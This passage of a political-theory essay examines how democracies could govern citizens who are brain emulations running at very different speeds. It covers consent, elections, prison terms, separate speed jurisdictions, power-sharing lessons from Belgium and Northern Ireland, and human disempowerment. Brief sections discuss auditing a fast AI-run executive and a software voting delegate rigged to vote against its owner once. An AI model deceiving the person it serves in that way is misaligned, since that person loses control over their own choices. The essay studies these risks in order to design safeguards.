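Courts have also treated staying in a place as consent. Cohen describes a loyalist from New Jersey who had fought against American independence and later went to court over an inheritance. The court decided that he was a citizen because he had stayed in New Jersey while the state was openly deciding on its constitution, when he could have left. Cohen calls this "lived consent". But if such a decision took six months, an emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would experience only about four and a half hours in which to hear of it, think it over and leave. It would be unfair to treat its staying as consent.

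Terms of office are hard to set when the voters and the office-holder live at different speeds. If a president ran at 1,000 times human speed and the term lasted four of the president's own years, human voters would have to vote every day and a half. It makes more sense to use the voters' clock, since the term exists for their benefit, but that only helps if the voters live at similar speeds. If the term follows the voters' clock, a fast president would probably also need successors within it, so voters might have to elect a party or a clan instead of a person.

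Neither subjective time nor calendar time works well for prison sentences. If a judge sentenced an emulation running at a thousand times human speed to ten subjective years, it would be free in less than four calendar days, perhaps while its human victim was still in hospital. If the sentence were ten calendar years, the prisoner would experience 10,000 years. Prisoners could also make a calendar sentence feel shorter by slowing down. At a thousandth of human speed, a prisoner would experience ten years as less than four days.

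The state could avoid both problems by running every prisoner at human speed, so that the two clocks match. But a fast offender would then return after ten years to colleagues who had gained 10,000 years of experience. Many emulations might find falling that far behind a worse punishment than prison itself.

Cohen argues that lost time is different from lost money because governments can't give it back. Emulations are a partial exception. If a court wrongly imprisoned an emulation for ten subjective years, the state could pay to run it for ten extra years. This would be better compensation than a human prisoner could get, although it wouldn't restore the years the emulation might have spent with a particular friend or child.

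### Fast governments and slow parliaments

The political theorist William Scheuerman, in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), argues that faster social and economic change has upset the separation of powers. Liberal thinkers expected executives to act quickly and legislatures and courts to act slowly. In the article *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* (2002), Scheuerman cites Alexander Hamilton, a leading defender of the United States Constitution. Hamilton thought quick decisions in a legislature usually did more harm than good, but wanted one person to head the executive so that it could act with speed and secrecy.

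If events move faster and call for faster responses, the executive will tend to gain power because it is the branch built for speed. Emergencies make this worse, since an executive can invent or exaggerate a crisis and then claim that parliament has no time to debate it. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* similarly describes governments that increasingly sideline parliaments and courts because they slow decisions down.

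The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Scheuerman himself says that only systematic research could show whether acceleration has helped executives grow. Kees van Kersbergen's *SLOMODEMO proposal* likewise notes that theories of social acceleration lack causal and empirical precision. Executives may have grown for other reasons, such as wars and larger welfare states.

The problem is easier to show if the executive consists of fast emulations. A human committee that met weekly to question a ministry running at 1,000 times human speed would have 19 years of the ministry's work to cover at each meeting. If parliament debated a bill for 30 days, civil servants at that speed would live through 82 years, and few of those who drafted the bill would still be at work to answer questions.

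Scheuerman ends by doubting that deliberation has to be slow. In Hamilton's time, representatives spent days travelling, and letters could take weeks to arrive. Modern communications let many people exchange views at once. A large executive branch, meanwhile, can be very slow even in a dictatorship. Emulations would make his doubt much stronger, because a parliament of emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could hold a month of debate in 43 minutes.

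But speeding up parliament wouldn't speed up its human voters. A member could read a bill, consult experts and revise their position while a human constituent was having lunch. A five-minute phone call from that constituent would take up three and a half days of the member's time, so few members would probably answer. The executive would lose its advantage over parliament, but human voters would have less control over both.

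### Fisher's proposals for legislatures

In *Liberty by Design*, Jordan Fisher (2025) considers a similar race between branches of government, although he writes about artificial intelligence rather than emulations. He expects the executive to automate first by default. His chapter *Rapid fire governance* offers ideas for debate, not all of which he endorses. One is that the law should give the United States Congress AI systems as strong as the executive's and the same total computing power. Automated inspectors vetted by both branches would have access to everything the executive's systems read, wrote or reasoned through.

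If Congress found that the executive was breaking the constitution, it could stop paying for the executive's computing. Fisher says this power must work quickly, because a month's delay might allow the equivalent of years of subversion. At 1,000 times human speed, a month would be equivalent to 82 years.

Equal computing power would help Congress find out what the executive was doing, but human members would still need time to decide how to respond. If they took a week to vote, the executive would have 19 years of its own time to hide the evidence or make the change irreversible. The inspectors would probably need the power to act first and have Congress review their decision later. Anyone who corrupted the inspectors could then shut down the government.

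To deal with corrupted systems, Fisher proposes having several independently built AI systems audit one another. He wants the first audits to happen while humans are still building the systems, so that people can check the first ones by familiar methods. He also proposes using AI to help the courts scale up. This seems necessary in a state with emulations, where a ministry could break the law and benefit for decades of its own time before a human judge began reviewing the case.

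If the executive's staff are emulations, cutting off their computing would also pause citizens, most of whom might have done nothing wrong. Slowing the ministry to human speed would be milder, because its staff would remain conscious and able to defend themselves. A week of debate in Congress would then give them only a week to cause further trouble. It would be safer to let inspectors order a temporary slowdown than a shutdown.

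### Proxies and software delegates

Fast citizens could have the frequent elections they need if slow citizens didn't have to prepare for every one. In *Reimagining Democracy*, a 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier asks whether some officials should serve for ten years and others for ten days. He also describes "liquid democracy", in which people assign their votes to representatives of their choice. They might choose one person for health and another for defence, and in the purest version they could switch at any time, with no election days.

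Standing proxies change how the limit on speed ratios applies. If nobody should wait more than ten subjective years between elections, emulations at 1,000 times human speed need one every 3.65 calendar days. A human who needs 30 days to deliberate could keep the same proxy through about eight elections and then reconsider. A retiree at a thousandth of human speed would need 82 calendar years for the same deliberation, and its proxy would vote in about 8,200 elections during that time.

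The proxy may also change a great deal between reviews. Slow citizens might prefer a fast representative, because a human couldn't follow a debate among fast emulations. But an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 82 years in the month a human took to decide whether to keep it. By then it might have changed its opinions completely, or retired. Lobbyists would also have what the emulation experiences as eleven months to influence it during the eight hours its human supporters slept.

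Software could stay closer to the voter's original instructions. Schneier asks how we would feel about a device in our pocket that voted for us thousands of times a day, using preferences it inferred from our behaviour. Fisher imagines a personal AI that reads speeches, court rulings and executive orders directly and looks for contradictions. He wants such systems to be open source, including their training data, and every citizen to have a guaranteed supply of computing power that they can't sell.

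These safeguards would make it harder for a company or government to control the delegate, but they wouldn't settle what the delegate should do about a question its owner had never considered. Someone who drives to work every day might still support a road toll after hearing the arguments. A delegate that inferred opposition from the driving, and voted before the person had heard them, would vote wrongly.

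Random checks could catch an error-prone delegate. Suppose it casts 1,000 votes a day, gets 1% of them wrong, and its owner checks ten at random each day. After 30 days, the owner would have about a 95% chance of having found at least one mistake, but the delegate would already have cast around 300 wrong votes. If a dishonest manufacturer programmed it to vote against its owner's wishes only once, in the vote that mattered most, the owner would almost certainly miss it.

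Delegates are therefore better suited to routine decisions that are easy to reverse. A human might let software vote on a data centre's maintenance schedule, but letting it vote on a constitutional amendment would be reckless, no matter how well it had predicted its owner's opinions on maintenance.

Standing proxies also need some protection against sudden changes of government. If emulations can move their votes at any moment, a majority could form and take power while most humans are asleep. The state could require a new majority to last for a calendar week before it takes office. This would give humans time to respond, but emulations would experience that week as another 19 years under an unpopular government.

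### Laws that expire in subjective time

Cohen told Carroll that Thomas Jefferson thought the dead should never rule over the living. Jefferson used calculations of lifespan to argue that political arrangements should expire after about a generation, so that the people living under them could renew or replace them.

If laws expired after each generation, and a generation is 35 subjective years, they would expire every 13 calendar days for emulations at 1,000 times human speed and every 35,000 calendar years for retirees at a thousandth of human speed. Expiry seems well suited to fast emulations, which may find themselves bound by laws that nobody they know ever voted for. But if the fastest citizens' clock governed every law, a human parliament would have to renew the whole legal code about 28 times a year.

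Humans could lose protections this way without anyone voting to remove them. Suppose a law against confiscating pensions expired because parliament missed the deadline by a day. Fast emulations would experience that day as almost three years, during which they could legally take the pensions. Expiry would be safer if the clock depended on whom the law governed. A rule on how often emulations may change employers could expire in their subjective time. A pension law that protects humans could expire in calendar time, if it expired at all.

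Expiry would at least clear away old rules. Scheuerman warns that when constitutions are easy to amend, legislators fill them with quick fixes that soon become obsolete and make the law harder to understand. A fast parliament could do this on a much larger scale. If it ran at 1,000 times human speed and passed one law each subjective week, it would pass about 143 laws every calendar day, and few humans would have the patience to find out which still mattered.

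### Slowing down to take part

Citizens could change speed to take part in politics, instead of the law changing to suit different speeds. Anders Sandberg, who helped to set the agenda for research on emulation, raised the related question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time, so that it can interact with the people outside. He discussed it in his paper *Ethics of brain emulations* and in a 2013 talk, which io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reported under the name "time-rate rights".

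Overcoming Bias' *Random Rights Are Bad* quotes Sandberg's argument that emulations need access to real-time interaction if they are to enjoy human rights. Most of these rights involve dealing with other people and institutions, and a slow emulation can't use them if conversations are over before it can respond. A very fast one would find humans impossibly slow, and even light-speed signals would seem delayed. Sandberg adds that contact with other emulations isn't enough for equal citizenship, because the virtual world depends on the physical one.

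Hanson replied in the same post that a right can remove options. If every meal had to come with free drinks and a waiter, food trucks would close and some people could no longer afford to eat out. Similarly, if the law required every emulation to run at human speed, an emulation that had planned to run 1,000 times slower would cost about 1,000 times as much, and many slow emulations might never be started.

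Hanson also thought that Sandberg's reasoning would justify forbidding people to live in remote places or refuse a smartphone, since these choices also cut them off from society. Readers pointed out that a right needn't be compulsory, so emulations could waive the right to run at human speed. One reader thought the right was meant to stop people from making emulations in order to abuse them. Another thought Hanson was responding to the worry that rich emulations might run so fast that poor ones would have no say in important decisions.

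The readers' reply defeats Hanson's objection if someone other than the emulation's maker pays for the right. If the maker must pay, even a waivable right could raise the cost of making slow emulations, unless the emulation can agree beforehand to waive it. But a much smaller right would be enough for politics. The state could pay for each slow emulation to run at human speed for 30 days before an election and then let it slow down again.

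Over a four-year term, this would use only 2% of the computing of an emulation running at human speed. But a retiree at a thousandth of human speed normally uses so little that 30 days at human speed would multiply its computing for the term by about 21. If a state had millions of very slow retirees, the grant might be one of its largest expenses. Granting three subjective days instead would cost a tenth as much and still be far better than the day and a half that the retiree would otherwise experience during the term.

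Fast emulations would have the opposite problem. Slowing down saves them money but puts them behind their colleagues. An emulation at 1,000 times human speed that slowed to human speed for a one-hour public meeting would miss 42 subjective days of work. If it joined a 30-day campaign at human speed, it would fall 82 subjective years behind, which few emulations with jobs could manage.

Fast citizens could send copies instead. A copy at human speed would cost a thousandth as much to run as its fast original, so the original could keep working while the copy took part. This would work for an afternoon's meeting. But after a 30-day campaign, the copy would represent someone who had lived another 82 years and might no longer agree with it. Even if the original sent a new copy each day, almost three years would pass for it between copies.

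It is easier to ask a few people to slow down than to ask everyone. Schneier describes assemblies of a few hundred randomly chosen citizens who hear from experts and debate an issue for a few weeks before deciding. Fisher thinks AI could make such assemblies cheap enough to run millions at once. A state could choose members of every speed and have them meet at human speed. It could pay fast members who fell behind as a result, and provide computing to slow members who couldn't afford to keep up. All members would hear the same arguments for the same amount of time, which no election campaign shared by fast and slow citizens could achieve.

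### Making fast decisions wait

The state could also let fast citizens decide quickly but delay the effect of any decision that binds slow ones. If a fast parliament voted to divert a river to cool computers, the decision might take effect 60 calendar days later, so that humans had time to read the plan, organise and challenge it.

The delay would be of little use unless somebody had the power to stop the decision. Humans might get that power through a referendum, a court or a chamber of their own. Any of these would also make the delay harder on fast emulations, which would wait 164 subjective years and might then see the decision blocked.

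If a new rule is easy to reverse, the state could let it take effect at once and give slow citizens 60 days to cancel it. A small rise in electricity prices could work this way, with refunds if humans rejected it. This would be much easier on the emulations, though cancelling a rule after 164 subjective years could disrupt contracts and careers that depended on it. Decisions that can't be reversed, such as executing someone or demolishing a town, should wait for the full period.

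Some emergencies need an immediate response. An attack on a computer network that lasts one calendar minute would last 17 hours for fast emulations, and they would reasonably want to respond before it was over. But a fast government could call almost anything an emergency, since 60 days would always be longer than its members' careers. Given Scheuerman's warning about invented crises, it would be safer to list the permitted emergency powers in advance and have each use lapse within a calendar day unless slow citizens' representatives renewed it.

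Clans would still have an incentive to describe their laws as affecting only emulations. They could describe a change to working hours in a data centre this way even if it raised electricity prices in a nearby town. Officials would need to decide which laws bind slow citizens before those citizens had time to read them. The more decisions officials left to emulations alone, the closer the state would come to having separate governments for different speeds.

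## Would separate jurisdictions for different speeds work?

A state could govern fast and slow citizens together for some purposes and let each group govern itself for the rest. A speed jurisdiction is a political unit whose members all run at similar speeds. If the 10,000 emulations in the example state formed one, they could hold elections every 35 calendar hours, or every four subjective years. The million biological humans could keep their four-year terms. The hard part is deciding which matters each group may settle alone, because both would still depend on the same rivers, power stations and army.

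### Why minds might sort themselves by speed

On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that emulations who often talk to each other would benefit from running at similar speeds, and that those who deal with humans would stay near human speed. Two emulations at different speeds could still talk if the slower one moved to faster hardware for the meeting, but somebody would have to pay for the hardware and the switch. He therefore expects speeds to clump. His ratio of about eight between clumps is a rough guess, since he used steps of 16 in an earlier talk.

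The fastest emulations would also have a reason to live close together. They would meet in virtual reality while their brains stayed where they were and exchanged signals. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, puts the fastest human reaction time at about a tenth of a second, and people don't notice much shorter delays. An emulation at 1,000 times human speed reacts in a ten-thousandth of a second, and light travels about 30 kilometres in that time. A signal has to go out and a reply has to come back, so the other emulation can be at most 15 kilometres away. For a speed factor *s*, the limit is

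*distance = 15,000 km / s*

The table compares this limit with the wait for a reply from the other side of the world, 20,000 kilometres away.

| Speed factor | Farthest distance for a seamless meeting | Subjective wait for a reply from the other side of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 km | 0.13 seconds |
| 8 | 1,900 km | 1 second |
| 64 | 230 km | 9 seconds |
| 1,000 | 15 km | 2.2 minutes |
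| 1,000,000 | 15 metres | 37 hours |

Signals on today's circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, according to *Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's book. That speed would halve the distances and double the waits.

Hanson expects most fast emulations to crowd into city centres, with slower ones further out, and thinks cities may divide into regions for different speeds. The boundaries between those regions would be natural political borders.

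But signal delay alone is a weak reason for a border. In *Henson On Ems*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson discusses the engineer Keith Henson, who imagined emulations at a million times human speed breaking up into separate cultures, each a few hundred metres across, much as the Roman Empire broke up when its communications failed. Henson assumed that a culture can't extend beyond the distance at which a reply takes two subjective seconds. Hanson answers that people had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and that we still have many cultures now that messages take no time. Even the fastest emulations in the table would wait only a day and a half of subjective time for a reply from anywhere on Earth. They could share a worldwide government if they all ran at the same speed, but would find it much harder to share one with humans, even humans in the same building.

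A speed jurisdiction could include several clumps. Ten eightfold steps cover a range of about a billion, enough to reach from a thousandth of human speed to a million times human speed. If each jurisdiction took in three neighbouring clumps, its fastest members would run 64 times as fast as its slowest, and four jurisdictions would cover the whole range. Members could still share a calendar that gives everyone 30 days to deliberate and makes no one wait more than ten years, since that works up to a ratio of about 120.

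Wider jurisdictions would also divide fewer workplaces. In his talk, Hanson describes a firm of 341 people in which one manager, running 21 times faster than the staff, replaces the top 21 bosses. If each clump had its own government, the manager and the staff would live under different employment laws, and the staff would have no vote on the laws that applied to their manager.

### Territory, functions and federations

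The simplest option is to draw a border around the fast hardware and treat everyone whose mind runs inside it as a resident. Humans already live in separate territories, and courts know how to handle borders. But one data centre could run a programmer at 1,000 times human speed and a retiree at a thousandth of human speed. Either could change speed without moving, or quickly move to another city over a communication line. To keep its residents at similar speeds, the territory would need legal minimum and maximum speeds and would have to expel people who broke them.

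Another option is to divide government by task. The economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger have proposed "functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions", each of which does one job, such as running schools, and raises its own taxes to pay for it. A jurisdiction's borders depend on its job, so a citizen can belong to several that cover different areas, and can leave a bad one for a competitor. *A New Concept of European Federalism* recommends the system for Europe, and objects that European treaties have restricted competition between governments while promoting it between firms. Switzerland's separate school districts work partly like this, as does the California water district in the *Salyer* case, although members of the water district can't easily join another.

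Single-purpose jurisdictions suit citizens of different speeds because the line between fast and slow doesn't have to be the same for every purpose. Emulations that practise medicine at 1,000 times human speed could run their own licensing board, while everyone who draws water from a river would belong to the river authority. Competition would work well for licensing boards, since an unhappy doctor could join another, but it would do little for the river authority because people downstream can't choose a different river.

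A human who belonged to 12 units, each with a monthly vote, would also have 144 elections a year to follow. When two units wanted the same electricity, some higher body would have to choose between them.

A federation provides that higher body. Speed jurisdictions handle what concerns their own members, and a common government handles what they share. The table shows one way to divide responsibilities in the example state.

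| Matter | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations' working hours, training and licences | The fast jurisdiction | Delays cost its members years |
| Schools, hospitals and care homes for biological humans | The human jurisdiction | Few emulations use them |
| Daily running of power and cooling | A utility with members from both groups | Both groups use the same network |
| Land, rivers, defence and the total amount of hardware | The common government | One group's choice limits the other's |
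| Crimes that cross jurisdictions | Common courts | Neither group should judge its own dispute |
| Moving between jurisdictions | The common government | Each side could use the rules to gain votes |

### Who decides where the line goes?

Any such table raises the boundary problem, the question of who should take part in which democratic decision. In a paper collected in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman 2022), the political theorist David Miller separates three questions: who may take part in the body that decides, where and to whom its decisions apply, and which decisions it may make. The answers fit together for the emulations' licensing board, because emulations elect it, its rules apply to emulations, and it decides only about licences. If the board could also decide where its members released hot water, its rules would still apply only to emulations, but the humans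 downstream would have good reason to want a vote.

Another contributor, Robert Goodin, thinks the best reason for defining electorates by territory is that neighbours deal with one another more often, over a wider range of matters, more deeply and with greater certainty than strangers do. In his view, proximity was useful only as a sign of these dealings. He argues that now that people have deep and frequent dealings with others far away, the same reasoning favours extending the vote beyond a state's borders.

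Fast emulations would complicate Goodin's argument, because living side by side would no longer guarantee much contact. Suppose the 10,000 emulations run in a few buildings next to a human town. They live through 2.7 years of work and friendship with one another in one calendar day, and exchange perhaps a few sentences with anyone in the town. If frequency of contact decided who should vote together, the emulations would have their own electorate. But their computers heat the town's river every day, and a power cut in the town could stop them all. These effects are deep and certain however rarely the two groups talk. Goodin's reasons for sharing an electorate therefore favour separate bodies for some matters and a common body for others.

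They leave open who should approve the division. In a single referendum with equal votes, humans would have 99% of the ballots and could put every power station on their side of the line. Holding separate referendums for humans and emulations would require the state to have already sorted its citizens into those groups. Frederick Whelan, whom Goodin quotes, concluded that democratic results depend on earlier, "inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who belongs. Goodin finds this unsatisfactory because it casts doubt on the legitimacy of everything the community later decides.

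It would be reasonable to start by requiring both groups to approve the division, and then let them revise it. But if they reviewed it every ten calendar years, nearly 300 generations of 35 subjective years would pass for the emulations between reviews. Either group should probably be able to request a review at any time, though any change would still need both groups' consent.

### Matters that won't stay apart

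Some of the most important decisions would affect both jurisdictions, however they were divided. For example, suppose the fast jurisdiction starts with 1% of the state's electricity and its use doubles each month, in line with Hanson's forecast for the emulation economy. After seven months it would need 128% of the state's supply. Computers ten times more efficient would delay this by a little over three months. A law on how many computers emulations may run could therefore leave humans without power within a year, even though it would appear to concern only the fast jurisdiction.

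Heat from a fast jurisdiction would also affect its neighbours. Henson put each of his million-times-faster communities in the deep ocean for cooling. He calculated that one would hold about 28 million emulations and use 540 gigawatts, around 15% of the world's present average electricity use. Hanson doubts that many emulations could afford to run so fast, and warns that Henson's guess about the size of the hardware could be far off. Even if the true power use were a hundredth as large, a place only a few hundred metres across would release as much heat as several large power stations.

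The jurisdictions would also need a common defence. If the fast jurisdiction had its own army, a quarrel with another country could become a war and end while human voters slept. The common government could employ fast officers to respond to sudden attacks and set limits on their powers in advance.

Crimes inside computers are harder to assign to a jurisdiction. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft, because a thief with a copy of someone's brain file could torture or enslave the copy, or extract its secrets. Suppose a thief runs a stolen copy at 1,000 times human speed on a home computer in the human jurisdiction. If the police there need a week to get a warrant, the copy will spend 19 subjective years in captivity. Police from the fast jurisdiction could find the copy sooner, but they would be searching the home of someone who had no vote on their powers.

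A common court could keep fast judges on duty to authorise a search within minutes, and let human judges review it afterwards. To make the search less intrusive, temporary copies of police officers could carry it out and report only violations of the law, as Hanson suggests.

Citizens who change speed would cause trouble for any arrangement. If a worker speeds up for a meeting with the boss, it would be silly to change that worker's citizenship for the afternoon. A waiting period would avoid this, but measuring it in either calendar time or subjective time would cause problems. For a newcomer to the fast jurisdiction, running at 1,000 times human speed, a wait of 30 calendar days would last 82 subjective years, through about 20 elections. A wait of 30 subjective days would take only 43 minutes and cost about as much as running at human speed for a month, so a party could easily pay for supporters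 to qualify before an important vote.

The state could let people change jurisdiction quickly for local purposes but keep them on the same roll for common elections until the end of the common term. An emulation that retired to a thousandth of human speed would stay on the fast roll for up to four years. This seems fair to the retiree, who may still have friends, savings and copies in the fast jurisdiction. In Bowman's collection, Ashwini Vasanthakumar similarly argues that exiles with a stake in how their political community fares should keep a say in some of its decisions. The argument applies most directly to an emulation that slowed down because it could no longer afford to run fast.

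### A chamber for each speed

The common government needs a way to make decisions when one group has 1% of the citizens but 91% of the time lived in the state. It could have a chamber for each group and require a majority in both to pass a bill. This double majority would give each group a veto.

Under a double majority, 10,000 emulations that share one veto will still share one veto after they split into 10 billion copies. No system of weighting has this advantage. A clan could use copies to take control of the fast chamber, but not to outvote the humans, as long as the copies stayed on the fast roll.

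The humans would lose this protection if the law assigned people to chambers by their present speed. Each emulation could split into 1,000 copies running at human speed, and the ten million copies would outnumber the humans ten to one in the human chamber. The emulations could also keep a few fast members in the other chamber, and so control both. To prevent this, the state could keep copies on the same electoral roll as the person they came from, or reserve one chamber for biological humans. The second rule would be easier to enforce, but it would divide citizens by what they are made of rather than by speed.

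Letting people choose a chamber would be worse. In Brussels regional elections, voters can choose between Dutch-speaking and French-speaking lists without proving which language they speak, and each language group has a fixed number of seats. If the example state gave voters the same choice, 10,000 humans, only 1% of the human population, could vote in the fast chamber and match the entire emulation population.

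Giving every speed clump its own chamber with a veto would also be a mistake. Suppose each chamber approves 80% of bills and the chambers decide independently. Two chambers would both approve 64% of bills, but 11 would all approve only 9%. Real chambers would influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they are a reason to group neighbouring clumps together.

Vetoes favour whoever benefits from the existing rules. The American politician John C. Calhoun argued in the 1840s that each major interest should be able to block national laws, and he most wanted to protect slaveholding. If the law treated emulations as property when the chambers first met, a human veto could keep it that way. Humans and emulations would both need full citizenship before a double majority could be fair.

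### What Belgium and Northern Ireland show

Belgium has shared power between language groups for decades. Its constitution requires equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, apart from the prime minister. Some laws need a majority in each language group in both houses of parliament, as well as two-thirds of all the votes. After the election of June 2010, the parties took 541 days to form a government.

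Belgians still had working schools, roads and police during those 541 days. Regional and community governments already controlled many services, a caretaker government ran the rest, and temporary budgets let spending continue. This is evidence that a federation can survive deadlock at the top if lower levels of government make most daily decisions. The two language groups also run separate schools in Brussels, which is good evidence that overlapping governments can serve people who live side by side.

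Sharing power between groups can leave a place without a government, as it has in Northern Ireland. Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other, and some decisions need support from both unionists and nationalists. The First Minister and deputy First Minister have equal powers, and when either resigns, the other loses office too. A resignation in January 2017 left Northern Ireland without an executive for three years, and another in February 2022 did so for two. Civil servants kept departments running, but in 2018 the courts ruled that a senior official had no power to approve a waste incinerator without a minister. The UK Parliament stepped in on some matters, including same-sex marriage and abortion, but a state with emulations might have no higher parliament to do this.

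Northern Ireland has also had trouble with group labels. In November 2001 David Trimble needed more unionist votes to return as First Minister, so three members of the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither side, registered as unionists. Their aim of saving the power-sharing government was respectable, but three people were able to change the result by changing their label. Emulations could do the same by changing their speed, if speed determined their label.

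In the Northern Ireland Assembly, members who register as "other" count towards the total in cross-community votes, but not towards the support required from each main group. Emulations at 30 times human speed might be in a similar position if the state had one chamber for humans and another for emulations at around 1,000 times human speed. They would have to join a group whose problems were quite unlike their own or accept a weaker vote.

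### What a deadlock costs each side

Belgium's 541-day deadlock would last almost 1,500 subjective years for emulations running at 1,000 times human speed, and Northern Ireland's three-year deadlock would last 3,000. Who suffers from a deadlock depends on what happens while the two sides disagree, so fast citizens would not always suffer more.

Suppose the emulations want land for a second data centre and can't build until both chambers agree. A one-year delay costs them 1,000 years of work in crowded conditions, while the humans can easily wait. The humans could demand almost anything in return. In a well-known bargaining model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982), two sides take turns proposing how to divide a gain, and neither gets anything until they agree. If offers follow quickly, the humans' share is

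*human share = r(e) / (r(e) + r(h))*

where *r(e)* and *r(h)* are the rates at which the emulations and the humans lose value by waiting, measured per calendar year. If both are equally impatient per subjective year, *r(e)* is 1,000 times *r(h)*, and the humans get 99.9% of the gain.

The result is extreme because the model leaves a lot out. Some emulations could pause until the dispute was over, which would make waiting less of a burden. Emulations would also have far more time to prepare each offer. Hanson, writing on Overcoming Bias, expects speed to be most valuable in important negotiations, where a faster mind can out-think a slower one. He adds that the slower party would tend to be easier to read. Human negotiators might therefore need fast advisers, even though they could easily wait.

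Now suppose that the humans want to limit the fast jurisdiction's use of electricity, and no limit applies until both chambers agree. A delay would then help the emulations. In one calendar year, 12 monthly doublings would multiply their use by about 4,000 if the supply allowed it. The shortage that the humans wanted to prevent would happen before their chamber finished its debate.

So the rule that applies during a deadlock can matter more than the number of votes needed to end it. The constitution could set an interim rule for each shared matter. For example, electricity use could grow by a small fixed amount each month until the chambers agreed on something else, and emulations could build on land already set aside for them but not take more. Belgium's temporary budgets are a modest example of this approach, since they let the government keep spending without deciding the next budget's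 contents.

An interim rule must give both sides a reason to negotiate. If the rule let electricity use grow by 1% a month, use would double in just under six years. That is almost 6,000 subjective years for the emulations, so they would want a better deal. The humans could probably accept this growth for a year or two, but not forever. Where no interim rule exists, an arbitration panel with members from both groups could impose one within a calendar day. The emulations would still wait 2.7 subjective years for it, but this is much shorter than the millennium they would experience during a calendar year of negotiation.

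### Self-government or segregation?

The great advantage of separate jurisdictions for fast citizens is that they could change their own rules without human support. In a common electorate with equal votes, they would need that support to change even a rule about their own working hours. In their own jurisdiction, they could propose the change, debate it for a subjective year and pass it within nine calendar hours. If it worked badly, they could repeal it the next day. Humans would benefit too, because emulations couldn't vote to close a human school, however numerous they became.

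Bostrom and Shulman warn that current human norms would not always be appropriate in a society with digital minds. That supports different rules where the two groups' lives differ, but not a lesser citizenship for either group, which has often been the result of separation.

South Africa's apartheid government also described separation as self-government. It assigned Black South Africans to ten "homelands" on about 13% of the country's land and declared four of them independent between 1976 and 1981. People assigned to those four lost their South African citizenship, including many who had never lived there. The homelands depended on South Africa for money and jobs, and no other country recognised the four as independent.

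A human majority could treat emulations in a similar way. It could give them a jurisdiction made up of rented computers, call them self-governing and take away their votes on electricity prices. The emulations could then make laws about everything except the computers and electricity they need to stay alive. A fair division would need the emulations' consent, and would leave them a vote in the common government and enough land and power to carry out their own decisions.

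Separation could do harm even if the law were fair. In *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), Elizabeth Anderson argues that segregation makes people in power ignorant of those they seldom meet, and less accountable to them. Humans and emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would already talk rarely, and separate schools, workplaces and elections would remove many of their remaining reasons to do so. Miller, in Bowman's collection, thinks that decisions about boundaries should take account of solidarity as well as political equality. An emulation that remembered growing up with a human sister would probably care what happened to her. After a year apart, which it would experience as 1,000 years among other emulations, it might care less.

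Supporters can answer that people may leave a jurisdiction they dislike. This argument is strong for emulations moving between two fast jurisdictions, because they can travel over a communication line, and a government that taxed them unfairly might lose most of its population in an afternoon. But every copy of a departing emulation's file would have to be removed, because a government that kept one could run it as a captive worker. Moving to faster jurisdictions would also cost more, so poor emulations would have fewer choices than rich ones.

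Biological humans would have almost no way to leave for a fast jurisdiction. They could become residents only by becoming emulations, and Hanson expects the first brain scans to destroy the brain. Even if scans were harmless, only the copy would move. Humans could move to another human jurisdiction, but the emulation economy would affect that one too.

Hanson compares humans living on their investments with today's retirees, whom nobody kills for their savings, partly because doing so would threaten institutions that everyone else relies on. The comparison is more reassuring if humans and emulations hold property under the same law, because a government that seized human pensions would make emulations' savings less safe too. A fast jurisdiction with its own property law could seize only what outsiders owned, so its citizens would have less to fear. Humans would be foreigners in a fully separate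 fast jurisdiction, even though nearly all of their income would come from there, and governments have often found it easier to take over foreign companies than those of their own voters.

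## How could slow humans lose their say, and what would protect them?

Humans could keep every political right they have today and still lose all influence over a state they share with fast emulations. They could also lose those rights, because copying or speed-weighted votes could turn the 10,000 emulations in the example state into an overwhelming majority, which could then vote to disenfranchise humans.

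In *Human Enhancements and Voting*, Blodgett-Ford (2021) considers a similar danger for people without enhanced bodies or brains. If enhancement became normal, other citizens might come to see unenhanced people as disabled and deny them the vote, in law or in practice. The majority could do this with rules that sounded fair, such as requiring every voter to pass a test on current legislation. A fast parliament could pass 143 laws a day, so a human who studied for the test would be out of date the next day.

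### Who chooses the options?

Voters also need some control over what they vote on. Suppose that only humans may decide what to do with a stretch of river, and fast officials merely arrange the votes. A third of the voters rank a park first, farms second and a cooling plant third. Another third prefer farms, then the plant, then the park. The rest prefer the plant, then the park, then farms. Two-thirds of voters therefore prefer the park to farms, two-thirds prefer farms to the plant, and two-thirds prefer the plant to the park.

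Officials who want the plant can hold a vote between the park and the farms, then a second vote between the winner and the plant. The park wins the first vote and the plant wins the second. The officials could make the park or the farms win instead by changing the order of the votes.

Human officials can use this trick too, but they rarely know voters' preferences so well. Officials running at 1,000 times human speed would have 19 subjective years to study them in the week before announcing the order. A mandatory delay would stop officials from starting to build before the vote, but not from choosing the questions. Humans would need the right to propose options and change the order, and they would have to notice the trick in time to use that right.

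### A state that no longer needs its voters

A vote is worth less if the government loses nothing by ignoring the voters. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve people partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and staff the police and army. They suspect this need matters more than elections. They are writing about AI systems that replace human workers, but fast emulations could do the same.

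Rentier states, for example, live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less need to listen to anyone else. Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

If tax were proportional to time lived, humans in the example state would at first pay about 9% of the total. If the emulation economy then doubled every month, their share would fall to almost nothing within a year. Under the shared vote, humans would still cast 99% of the ballots. Humans who owned the emulations' hardware would pay more tax, since the state could tax their profits, so owning assets might protect humans better than working would.

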